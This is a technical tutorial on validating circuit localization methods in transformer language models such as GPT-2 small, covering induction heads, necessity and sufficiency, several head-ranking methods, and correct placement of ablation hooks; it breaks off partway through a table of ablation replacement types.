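# Validating circuit localization methods by ablation in transformer language models

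## Circuits, attention heads and what ablation tests

Circuit localization is the search for the parts of a neural network that carry out a particular behaviour, such as repeating a name from earlier in a text. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations. A localization method takes a model and a behaviour and returns a list of parts. The list can be wrong, because a part may be active whenever the behaviour occurs without contributing to it, and the method may miss a part that matters. A standard check is ablation, in which researchers disable the listed parts, run the model again and measure what it can no longer do.

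Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, far fewer than most current language models, so analyzing its components takes relatively little compute.

### Tokens, loss and the residual stream

GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 or more. At each position in a text, it produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

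Loss measures how badly a prediction went. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 nats, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens gives about 10.8. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gave GPT-2 small four common words, a full stop and then the first three words again. The average loss on the fourth word was 0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.44.

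Between the incoming tokens and the outgoing probabilities, the model keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. In GPT-2 small this vector has 768 entries. It starts as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for its position. Twelve layers follow. Each contains twelve attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP, a small network that processes every position on its own. Each head and each MLP reads from the stream and adds its result to it. The stream that a layer receives at position $i$ is therefore an exact sum, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes as

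$$x_i = \text{emb}(t_i) + \text{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

where $t_i$ is the token, $c$ runs over all components in earlier layers, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ added. This way of looking at transformers comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component cancels it.

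### The two jobs of an attention head

An attention head has to settle where to take information from and what to do with it. For the first job, the head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key, and softmax turns the results into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. For the second job, the matrix $W_V$ extracts a value vector from each position, the weights mix these values together, and the matrix $W_O$ translates the mixture back into the format of the residual stream. At position $i$, head $h$ adds

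$$h(x)_i = W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h\, x_j$$

An attention head uses different matrices to determine where it attends and what it writes, and Elhage and colleagues treat the two as separable. This matters for localization because attention weights show only where the head attends. A head can attend to the right token and still write nothing that helps the prediction.

The output of the whole attention layer is the sum of its heads:

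$$\text{attn}(x)_i = \sum_{h} h(x)_i$$

Most software concatenates the results of all heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. This is faster than summing the heads' separate outputs and, as Elhage and colleagues show, mathematically equivalent. Because the heads' outputs add, ablating a head replaces one term in the sum with zero or another uninformative value and leaves the other heads in that layer unchanged. Heads in later layers do change, because they read the altered residual stream. An ablation therefore measures the head's own contribution together with its effect on everything downstream that relied on it.

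### How two heads copy a pattern

The best-understood behaviour of attention heads is in-context copying. For example, if a text has "A" at position 5, "B" at position 6 and "A" again at position 20, the model predicts "B" next. This copying takes two heads in different layers.

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each position to the one before it. At position 6 it adds a trace of A to the stream, so that this position now carries both the token B and the information that A came just before.
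2. An induction head in a later layer computes its query at position 20 from the current token, A. Its keys come from the traces that the previous-token head left behind. The query matches the key at position 6, and the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds at position 6 and so raises the logit of B.

Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in two-layer transformers without MLPs, and used the term composition for the general case of one head using another's output. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot do this. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested that explanation in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Their ordinary one-layer models never formed induction heads. They then changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous position's key, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With this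 change, one-layer models gained an ability to use earlier context that the ordinary ones lacked.

The mechanism works regardless of what A and B are, even in sequences of random tokens. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, when such a sequence repeats, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's logit. The rule can also produce wrong predictions on ordinary text. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models that had just formed induction heads became better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Removing an induction head can therefore improve some predictions while worsening others.

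Olsson and colleagues also ran early ablation tests on these heads. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier context. They considered the same evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they ran no ablations on their largest models. In GPT-2, they saw signs of another route to the same result. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. This route needs no previous-token head, so a list of previous-token heads and induction heads may not cover all of GPT-2's copying.

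### Circuits and localization claims

The previous-token head and the induction head together form a circuit, a set of model components and the connections between them that carries out one behaviour. The term predates its use for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces it to a 2020 research programme on image-recognition networks, in which researchers looked for interpretable features and the algorithms that connect them. In work on transformers, the units are usually coarser. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats a circuit as a set of nodes, typically attention heads and MLPs, and the edges along which information flows between them.

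*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit that set the pattern for later work. It performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues chose this task because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of cases, with an average gap of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some detect that a name has occurred before. Others use this signal to steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group they call name movers copies the remaining name to the output. The task is still one of the four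 in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit largely by hand. Most localization methods since then automatically score every component or connection for its importance to the behaviour and keep those above some threshold. Either way, the result is a claim about cause and effect. If certain heads carry out copying, then a model without them should fail at copying but keep most of its other abilities, such as recalling which country Paris is in.

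The second part is easy to neglect, and it can fail even when the first succeeds. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and composition, but removing a different task's circuit did nearly as much damage. The difference in accuracy loss between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's averaged 0.7 percentage points with one localization method and 5.4 with another. In the one model they examined closely, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLPs, so the finding may not apply to a short list of heads. Still, it shows that a large drop on the target task is poor evidence that the method has found components specific to that task.

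Ablation may also impair other behaviours because different circuits can share heads. Wang and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit includes induction heads but uses them for a different purpose, to mark where the repeated name first appeared. Removing induction heads should therefore disrupt this task as well as copying, even if the localization of copying is correct. Researchers have to account for this sharing when they decide which abilities should survive an ablation.

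### Necessity and sufficiency

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour breaks down without it, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour on its own. Let $M$ be the set of all the model's components, $C$ the proposed circuit, and $F(S)$ the model's performance when only the components in $S$ work normally. Necessity then means that $F(M \setminus C)$ is low, and sufficiency that $F(C)$ is high. Ablating the candidate heads tests only necessity. Researchers test sufficiency by ablating everything else, which is how they measure a circuit's faithfulness to the whole model.

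A circuit can have one of these properties without the other. Wang and colleagues explain why with a toy model that has two identical routes to the same answer, either of which is enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an OR gate and describes two other arrangements. In an AND gate the answer requires both routes, and in an ADDER gate each route contributes a share.

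| State of the model | OR gate | AND gate | ADDER gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes intact | correct | correct | full effect |
| One route removed | correct | fails | reduced effect |
| Both routes removed | fails | fails | no effect |

In the OR gate, each route is sufficient and neither is necessary, so a researcher who removes them one at a time sees no damage and may conclude that neither contributes to the answer. In the AND gate, each route is necessary and neither is sufficient. Removing the first route leaves the model running on the second, so the middle row of the table tests both whether the first is necessary and whether the second is sufficient. More generally, a set of components is necessary exactly when the rest of the model is not sufficient. When an ablation does no damage, the researcher may therefore learn more about the components that remain than about the heads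 that were removed.

Real models contain both arrangements. The two heads in the copying example form an AND gate, at least where no other route exists. The name movers behave more like one side of an OR gate. When Wang and colleagues removed all of them at once, the logit gap between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over.

Sufficiency also has a weaker sense, from activation patching, the technique of copying a component's output from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Corrupting either one breaks the completion, so both are necessary. When the model runs on random words with only the neuron's original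 output restored, it predicts "Prize" again. The head is still processing random words, but the restored value already contains the result of its work on the original prompt. By this test, the neuron is sufficient, even though it could not produce the answer if the head were disabled.

The necessary part of a circuit may also be much smaller than the sufficient part. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for distinguishing living from non-living things in four models. Many of the circuits that could reproduce the behaviour were large, yet disabling the 20 highest-ranked connections brought every model below a tenth of its normal performance on the study's faithfulness measure. A single kind of intervention is therefore rarely enough to validate a circuit. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls evidence strong only when patching restores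 the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples.

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, tested both properties on an induction circuit. They first trained a model on English text, then replaced its vocabulary and trained it again on different English text. After 30 million words of this second training, its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 70.9, compared with 88.4 for a model that started from random weights. To find the source of this advantage, they transplanted parts of the first model into a randomly initialized one before the second training. Transplanting the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads together preserved 79% of the advantage. When they instead reset these parts to random values and kept everything else, only 6% remained.

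By these figures the whole set was close to both sufficient and necessary, but this was not true of its parts. Resetting the first layer alone destroyed 70% of the advantage, while transplanting it alone carried over just 14%. Transplanting the six heads without the first layer carried over 15%. This is because the first layer's MLP adds a constant signal to the residual stream, and the previous-token head needs that signal to attend to the right place. A localization method that considers only attention heads would miss this MLP. The experiment measured a head start in training, which differs from the effect of switching off heads in a finished model because further training can let a network rebuild what it has lost.

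## Choosing candidate heads: what each localization method measures

Every ablation test starts from a list of untested candidate heads produced by a localization method. Methods measure different things, and their lists for the same behaviour can differ completely. On GPT-2 small, Wang ranked heads by where they attend when a sequence of random tokens repeats. The top five were L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10, where L5H1 is head 1 of layer 5, counting from zero. Huang removed each head in turn and ranked the heads by how much this impaired performance on a short copying task. That top five was L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0, which shares no heads with Wang's. The prompts differed, which may explain part of the gap, but the two rankings also measure different properties. An early head that supplies information to many later heads can be essential for copying even if it never attends to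 the token that the model should copy.

### Where a head attends

The simplest methods use a prompt for which researchers know where a head of a given type should attend. For induction heads, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave each model 1,000 common tokens followed by the same 1,000 tokens in the same order. If the first copy fills positions 1 to $N$, the $k$-th token of the second copy stands at position $N+k$. It first occurred at position $k$, and the token that followed it there stands at $k+1$. The induction score is a head's average attention weight on that position:

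$$I = \frac{A_{N+1,\,2} + A_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + A_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

A head that always attends only to the correct token scores 1, while one that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier positions scores below 0.001. Researchers score every head and take the highest-scoring ones as candidates.

The resulting list is a claim that these heads attend to the answer's position, but the method doesn't determine how many heads to include. Bajaj and colleagues tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that most heads within a model had similar scores. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so no obvious gap separates induction heads from the rest.

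A head's attention pattern can also be a poor indicator of its function. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, took heads with a clear attention pattern in a finished model and ablated the same heads at earlier points in training. In OLMo 1B, some heads end up attending mainly to the first token of the text. After 2 billion training tokens, these heads attended to it less than to a random position, yet removing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads did. In Pythia 1B, after 1 billion training tokens, the previous-token heads already attended to the previous token 74 times as strongly as to a random position, but removing them did not harm prediction. Xu estimated each standard deviation from only five random sets of heads, so the effect sizes are rough. Both cases also come from early in training, so they do not establish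 how often pattern and function differ in finished models.

### What changes when a component's output is replaced

Activation patching measures effects directly. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher stores the output of every component.
2. In the corrupt run, it processes a counterfactual prompt, altered so that the information needed for the behaviour is missing. For copying, this could be a prompt in which the current token never occurred before.
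3. In the patched run, the researcher takes one component's output from one of these runs and inserts it into the other. The rest of the model computes as usual, and the researcher records how the prediction changes.

Noising inserts a component's corrupt output into the clean run and tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising inserts its clean output into the corrupt run and tests whether the component is sufficient, in the weaker sense of the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. A high score means the component's output differs between the two prompts and the difference matters for the answer. A component that is essential but produces the same output on both prompts therefore scores zero.

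Conmy and colleagues automated this procedure in 2023 with ACDC, which works on the edges between components. ACDC starts from the model's full graph, patches edges with their counterfactual values, and deletes those whose effect on the output is below a chosen threshold. Researchers then take the heads at the ends of the remaining edges as candidates. This widens the claim from particular edges to whole heads, because ablating a head cuts all its connections, including those ACDC deleted as unimportant.

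The surviving edges also vary from run to run. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In each model, they ran the search three times on each of four token frequency bands, from rare to common, and on a control sample, which gave 75 circuits in total. The circuits differed between bands and even between repeated searches on the same band, but the differences had little effect on function. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. An edge that ACDC keeps may therefore be one of several that could serve the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

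Patching needs a separate run for every edge, and a large model has billions of them. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the score of the edge from component $i$ to component $j$ as

$$I_{ij} = (a_i - \tilde{a}_i)\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j}$$

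Here $a_i$ is the output of component $i$ on the original prompt, $\tilde{a}_i$ its output on the counterfactual prompt, $h_j$ the input to component $j$, and $z$ the model's output, such as the logit of the answer. The formula multiplies the change in $i$'s output by the sensitivity of $z$ to $j$'s input. It requires one run on each prompt and one backward pass.

The estimate is accurate only if the output changes linearly between the two prompts. Edin and colleagues use an attention calculation reduced to single numbers to show how it can fail. An input of 3 gives a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15, and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero would lower the result by 180. The gradient at 3 is 120, so the formula predicts a drop of 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true value. It adds the effect of setting the query to zero while holding the key at 15 to the effect of setting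 the key to zero while holding the query at 12. A later version, which uses integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. The average here is 60, which gives the correct drop of 3 × 60 = 180.

Another error affects exact patching as well. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information. If a researcher suppresses the attention score of one position, the softmax shifts its weight to the other, and the head's output stays the same. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient of each score is also very small here, although suppressing both scores would change the output. Their method, GIM, flattens the attention weights during the backward pass to approximate the effect of suppressing several scores together. Without such a correction, a method that perturbs one part at a time tends to miss redundant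 parts.

### What a head writes towards the answer

Researchers can also calculate a head's direct effect on the answer from an ordinary run, without replacing anything. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) introduces such a score, LOCOS, for questions about a short passage, the needle, hidden in a long text. Earlier detectors of retrieval heads required the token a head attends to most to be the one the model then generates. This works when the model copies its answer word for word. But in one of the paper's examples, a head has to attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write information that favours the name "Yuki", so the earlier criterion would miss it.

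LOCOS splits a head's output according to the position it came from. When the model is about to produce the answer token $y$ at position $t$, source position $j$ contributes

$$\phi_{tj} = A_{tj}\; u_y^{\top} W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The product $W_O W_V x_j$ is what the head would write if it attended only to position $j$, and $A_{tj}$ is the attention weight that position receives. The model uses the vector $u_y$ to convert the final residual stream into the logit of $y$. A head with an attention weight of 0.30 contributes nothing to this logit if its output has no component along $u_y$, while another head can contribute 1.3 with a weight of only 0.08.

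Some heads raise the logit of a common token wherever they attend. To cancel them, Gema and colleagues subtract the contribution of the surrounding text, scaled down to the length of the needle. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a context of $N$, the score at one answer token is

$$S_t = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{tj} \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{tj}$$

They average it over all answer tokens in trials where the model's answer contained more than half the words of the correct answer. A high score supports the claim that a head takes information from the needle and writes it in the direction of the answer. The writing term seems to improve the ranking somewhat. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads with the same formula but used only attention weights, removing the top heads did less damage in three of six models, about the same in two and more in one.

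The score covers only the direct path from a head to the output. A previous-token head, whose output is useful only because an induction head reads it, would score close to zero. This limitation could explain why the highest-scoring heads were concentrated in late layers in four of the six models. However, activation patching also placed its top heads in the upper layers of the two models where Gema and colleagues tried it. The two methods still chose mostly different heads, with two in common among their top tens in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B.

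### Which heads can communicate

Wang's method requires no prompts. It compares the weight matrix with which one component writes to the residual stream, $W$, with the matrix through which a later component reads from it, $R$. The coupling coefficient is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If the reader is insensitive to every direction in which the writer writes, $RW$ is zero and so is $C$. The maximum is 1, which requires both components to use a single direction, and the same one.

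Wang shows that $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl}$$

The weight $p_k$ is the share of the reader's total squared strength that lies in its $k$-th direction, $q_l$ is the same share for the writer's $l$-th direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between those directions. In a residual stream with $d$ dimensions, the squared cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages $1/d$. The $p_k$ sum to one, as do the $q_l$, so the chance level of $C^2$, meaning its expected value for two randomly oriented components, is $1/d$ whatever their strengths. In GPT-2 small this is 1/768, or about 0.0013.

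Too many connections score above chance for such a score to identify a circuit. One head can feed the queries, keys or values of another, so GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible connections between heads. On average over the three types, 47% of connections score at least two standard deviations above chance. Wang therefore compares each connection with others of the same type that span the same number of layers. A threshold that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5% leaves 1,051 connections.

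Wang grouped the heads by these connections using the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groups with more links among their members than random wiring would produce. It divided 133 of the 144 heads into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. The division is fairly stable across random seeds, with nine of ten runs producing five communities and one producing six. The community of 30 contains the five heads with the highest induction scores, two of the three name movers that Wang examined and the previous-token head L4H11. Of all the heads, L4H11 has the strongest connection to the keys of each of the five induction heads, as the copying mechanism requires.

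Heads in the same community can exchange information, but we can't tell from the weights whether they do so on a given text, or for what purpose. Wang chose to ablate the community of 30 because it contained the induction heads that attention scores had already identified. The prediction about the community's function therefore came from attention, and the weights determined only which heads belonged to it. The ablation destroyed nearly all in-context copying.

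### Which heads are active together

In the main experiments, Xu grouped heads by their behaviour across 2,000 prompts. For each prompt, Xu recorded the largest attention weight that each head gave to any single token, as a measure of how focused the head was. Xu then counted each head as "on" for the half of the prompts where it was most focused and "off" for the rest. To these on-off patterns Xu fitted an Ising model, a statistical model of interacting two-state units, using logistic regression to predict the state of each head from the states of all the others. The coefficients indicate how strongly the states of two heads are associated after accounting for the other heads, and a clustering algorithm groups heads with strong links.

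The clearest group was five heads in the first layer of OLMo 1B, all of which attend mainly to their own position. The average link within the group was 5.8 times as strong as the links outside it. But such a group is evidence only that its heads become focused on the same prompts. Xu points out that they may carry out a function together, share an input, or all add a similar bias that the rest of the model compensates for. The groups also depend on the text. When Xu compared clusters from artificial and natural prompts in the same model, the adjusted Rand index was between 0 and 0.15, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement.

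This method also uses attention labels. Xu chose the number of clusters that gave the closest match to a classification of heads by attention pattern, then selected as the candidate the cluster with the best combination of uniform labels, strong internal links and suitable size. The labels therefore influence which cluster is tested by ablation, although the clustering itself does not use them.

### Recovering a few heads from many random removals

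Heads can also be located by removing them. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing each one separately takes 1,024 evaluations. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, needed only 100 to 400, because they removed many heads at once. For GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, they proceeded as follows:

1. They drew 100 random sets of about 20 heads, balanced so that each head appeared in about two sets.
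2. They set the outputs of one set of heads to zero, measured the model's accuracy on 100 questions, and repeated this for every set.
3. They modelled the accuracies as $y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$. The entry $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if evaluation $i$ lacked head $j$ and 0 otherwise, $x_j$ is the effect of removing head $j$, $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy, and $\varepsilon$ covers noise and interactions between heads.
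4. They estimated $x$ and took the five heads with the most negative values.

A hundred measurements cannot normally determine 1,024 unknowns. Compressed sensing makes this possible by assuming that nearly all of the unknowns are zero. The Lasso, a form of regression, builds in this assumption by penalizing the sum of the absolute effects:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x\; \frac{1}{2m}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |x_j|$$

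where $m$ is the number of evaluations and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method also assumes that the effects of different heads add up. Two heads that form an OR gate violate this assumption. With these settings, a given pair is missing from the same evaluation in only about one search out of 25, so the method will usually overlook it.

Bair and colleagues then removed the five heads they had located and, for comparison, five random heads. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

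| Test | Five located heads | Five random heads |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −6.0 ± 5.8 |
| Simple arithmetic | −60.2 ± 4.3 | +0.9 ± 3.9 |
| Average of four general benchmarks | −1.0 ± 0.8 | −1.1 |

Most of the effect on GSM8K came from two heads, L16H21 and L15H13. Removing only these two lowered the score by about 35 points. Nikankin and colleagues found in an earlier study of arithmetic in the same model that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. The rest of the list is less reliable. Bair and colleagues compared their list with the ranking obtained by removing each head separately. With 100 evaluations, their method found on average half of the top two heads and a third of the top five. With 300 evaluations, it found two thirds of the top two and just over half of the top five.

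The small loss on general benchmarks is weaker evidence of specificity than it appears, because Bair and colleagues had filtered what they call universal heads out of their lists before they measured the damage to other abilities. Many abilities depend on these heads. Removing just one of them, L1H29, lowered scores by 81.3 points in mathematics, 63.4 in programming and 37.9 on the general benchmarks.

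### When the method and the test share an instrument

If researchers choose heads because removing them lowers accuracy, testing those heads by removing them again is partly circular. How circular the test is depends on what the localization method has in common with the ablation.

| Localization method | Runs the model | Replaces outputs | Shared with a later ablation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score | yes | no | often the type of prompt |
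| Activation patching, ACDC | yes | yes | the intervention, often the readout |
| Edge attribution patching | yes | no, estimates the effect | an approximation of the same effect |
| LOCOS | yes | no | the answer token |
| Coupling coefficient | no | no | nothing |
| Co-activation clustering | yes | no | in Xu's tests, the prompts |
| Compressed sensing | yes | yes | the intervention and the readout |

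Attention scores, coupling coefficients and co-activation are all measured without changing the model. Heads chosen by these measures could turn out to be irrelevant, so damage from removing them is new evidence that they matter. Noising a single head is already a form of ablation, because it replaces the head's normal output with its output on another prompt. Later ablating heads chosen this way can add information about their joint effect, but it cannot independently confirm that each one matters.

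Evaluating heads on fresh prompts can show whether their ranking depends on the prompts used, but not whether the localization method is biased. Huang located heads by zeroing them on one half of the prompts and evaluated them on the other half. Across all 144 heads, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so the choice of heads did not depend on which prompts were in the first half. But zeroing a head also removes its average output, which later layers have adapted to during training. If this disturbance accounts for some of the damage, it will do so in both halves, and the correlation will still be high.

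A better check changes the ablation method as well as the examples. Bair and colleagues repeated their test with each head's output fixed at its average instead of zero, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 36.3 points instead of 40.6. When they located heads on the arithmetic problems and tested them on GSM8K, accuracy fell by 37.2 points. Together with the work of Nikankin and colleagues, these results make it unlikely that the two main heads are an artefact of zeroing, but they do not show what the heads compute or why they matter. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) treats an ablation screen as a way to find heads worth investigating.

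LOCOS raises a subtler version of the problem. It selects heads whose output raises the answer's logit, so removing them should lower that logit even if they retrieve nothing from the text. Gema and colleagues tested this objection by removing the heads with the most negative scores, which they interpret as heads that support the answer mainly from outside the needle. Retrieval stayed close to normal, as it did when they removed random heads. This result weakens the objection but does not rule it out, because a head also gets a negative score if it lowers the answer's logit when it attends to the needle, and removing such a head should not harm retrieval.

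### What to fix before the test

Even with an independent method, researchers make choices that can decide the outcome. If they measure 144 heads with some noise, a few will look important by luck, and the five with the largest measured effects will on average look more important than they are. Huang guarded against this by splitting 200 prompts into two halves before calculating any effects and using only the first half to choose heads. Huang later committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 prompts, and the heads' specificity (the damage to copying minus the damage to arithmetic) fell from 0.139 to 0.056 nats. If Huang had instead tried several sample sizes and reported the best result, the reported figure would probably have remained 0.139.

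Bair and colleagues were less strict. They tried several settings for the number of evaluations and the share of heads removed, and kept the setting for which removing the top five heads hurt performance most on the 100 selection questions. They computed the final results on the full datasets, which include those questions. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, so their result on a different dataset is stronger evidence.

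The number of heads needs the same treatment, because removing more heads does not always do more damage. Bajaj and colleagues gave the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B a list of 500 random words, repeated one of them and measured the probability the model gave to the word that had followed it. The probability was 0.024 after they removed the 20 heads with the highest induction scores, 0.033 after 40 and 0.014 after 100. A researcher who picks the number of heads after seeing the results can make the same ranking look better or worse. Reporting the whole curve, as Bajaj and colleagues do, avoids this.

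Finally, before ablating any heads, researchers need to state what damage they expect, which abilities should survive, and how they will exclude heads whose removal harms every ability. Xu stated before each ablation that removing a real circuit should raise the loss and lower both the accuracy and the logit of the correct token. In one of five tests, removing the candidate cluster changed the loss far more than removing random heads did. The cluster would have passed if only the size of the change had counted, but it failed because the loss went down.

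## Removing a head: where to intervene and what to put in its place

Once researchers have a list of candidate heads, they have to disable them in a working model, usually by leaving the weights alone and overwriting each head's output while the model runs. They must decide where in the calculation to overwrite the output and what values to use. A mistake in either choice still produces plausible damage figures, so the results alone may not reveal it.

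### The point of intervention

In GPT-2 small, each of the twelve heads in a layer computes 64 numbers at every position, the attention-weighted mixture of its value vectors. Call this the head's summary, $z_h$. The software joins the twelve summaries into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_O$, which has 768 rows and 768 columns. Leaving out a constant bias, the layer's attention output is

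$$y = W_O \begin{pmatrix} z_1 \\ \vdots \\ z_{12} \end{pmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^h z_h$$

where $W_O^h$ is the block of 64 columns that belongs to head $h$. Before the multiplication, each head has 64 entries to itself. Afterwards, each of the 768 entries of $y$ is a sum of contributions from all twelve heads.

It is easy to zero 64 consecutive entries of $y$ by mistake instead of 64 entries of the input to $W_O$. This removes a twelfth of the entries that every head writes to and leaves 704 of the target head's 768 entries in place. For example, suppose a layer has two heads, each summarized by one number. The summaries are 3 and 1, and the rows of the output matrix are (1, 4) and (2, −1), so the output is (5, 11). Removing the first head correctly leaves (2, −1), which is what the second head writes. Zeroing the first entry of the output instead gives (0, 11), which still includes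 the 12 that the first head contributed to the second entry.

Huang found this error in existing code. Programmers usually intervene with a hook, a function that runs whenever the model reaches a certain module and can change the module's input or output. In the standard GPT-2 software, the attention module multiplies by $W_O$ before returning its output, so a hook on that output acts too late. The list has 768 entries both before and after the multiplication, so the program runs without an error message.

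Huang removed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, once with each hook, and compared the effects on the short copying task. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their top fives had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with six layers, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again did not overlap. The ranking from the wrong hook is therefore almost no help in identifying which heads matter.

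The correct hook acts on the input to $W_O$. Huang's code includes tests that run before the experiment and check three things:

1. The correct hook sets the target head's entries in the input to $W_O$ to zero and leaves all other entries unchanged.
2. Once the hook is gone, the model's output is exactly what it was before.
3. The wrong hook changes the logits but leaves the input to $W_O$ untouched.

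Counting how many entries of $y$ change is a quick way to check that the hook is in the right place. Removing one head correctly should change nearly all 768 entries, while the wrong hook changes at most 64. A change in the model's predictions is no evidence of correct placement, as the third check shows. Checking that the twelve removals add up to the layer's whole output is not enough either, because the wrong hook also covers every entry exactly once.

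### Heads that share keys and values

Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. Liu (2026) studied three such models in *The Readout Shortcut*. Six query heads share each key-value head in Qwen2.5-1.5B (12 query heads and 2 key-value heads), four in Llama-3.2-1B (32 and 8), and two in Gemma-2-2B (8 and 4).

Each query head still has its own attention weights, summary and columns in the output matrix, so researchers can remove it separately. Liu did this by setting the head's columns to zero, which has the same effect as zeroing its summary. Overwriting the shared value vectors would affect every head in the group, which is six heads in Qwen.

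The sharing also makes small effects harder to interpret. Bair and colleagues sometimes found several heads for the same task in one group, such as the arithmetic heads in Llama-3.2-1B. They suggest that these heads may draw on the same information in the shared keys and values. If so, removing one head leaves that information available to the others, and the damage may be small even though the model depends on the shared values. Testing this requires removing the whole group, with other whole groups as controls.

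### Four kinds of replacement

The second decision is what to replace the head's summary with. Let $z_h(x)$ be the summary on input $x$, and let $X'$ be another input drawn independently from the same kind of text. Let $M(x)$ be the intact model's prediction, and $M_h(x, a)$ its prediction when $a$ replaces the summary.

| Ablation | Replacement for $z_h(x)$ | What is abnormal for later layers |
|---|---|---|
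| Zero | $0$ | The head's usual average output is missing |
| Mean | $\bar z_h = \mathbb{E}\,[z_h(X')]$ | The average may be unlike any output the head produces |
| Resample | $z_h(X')$ | The output is real but belongs to a different input |
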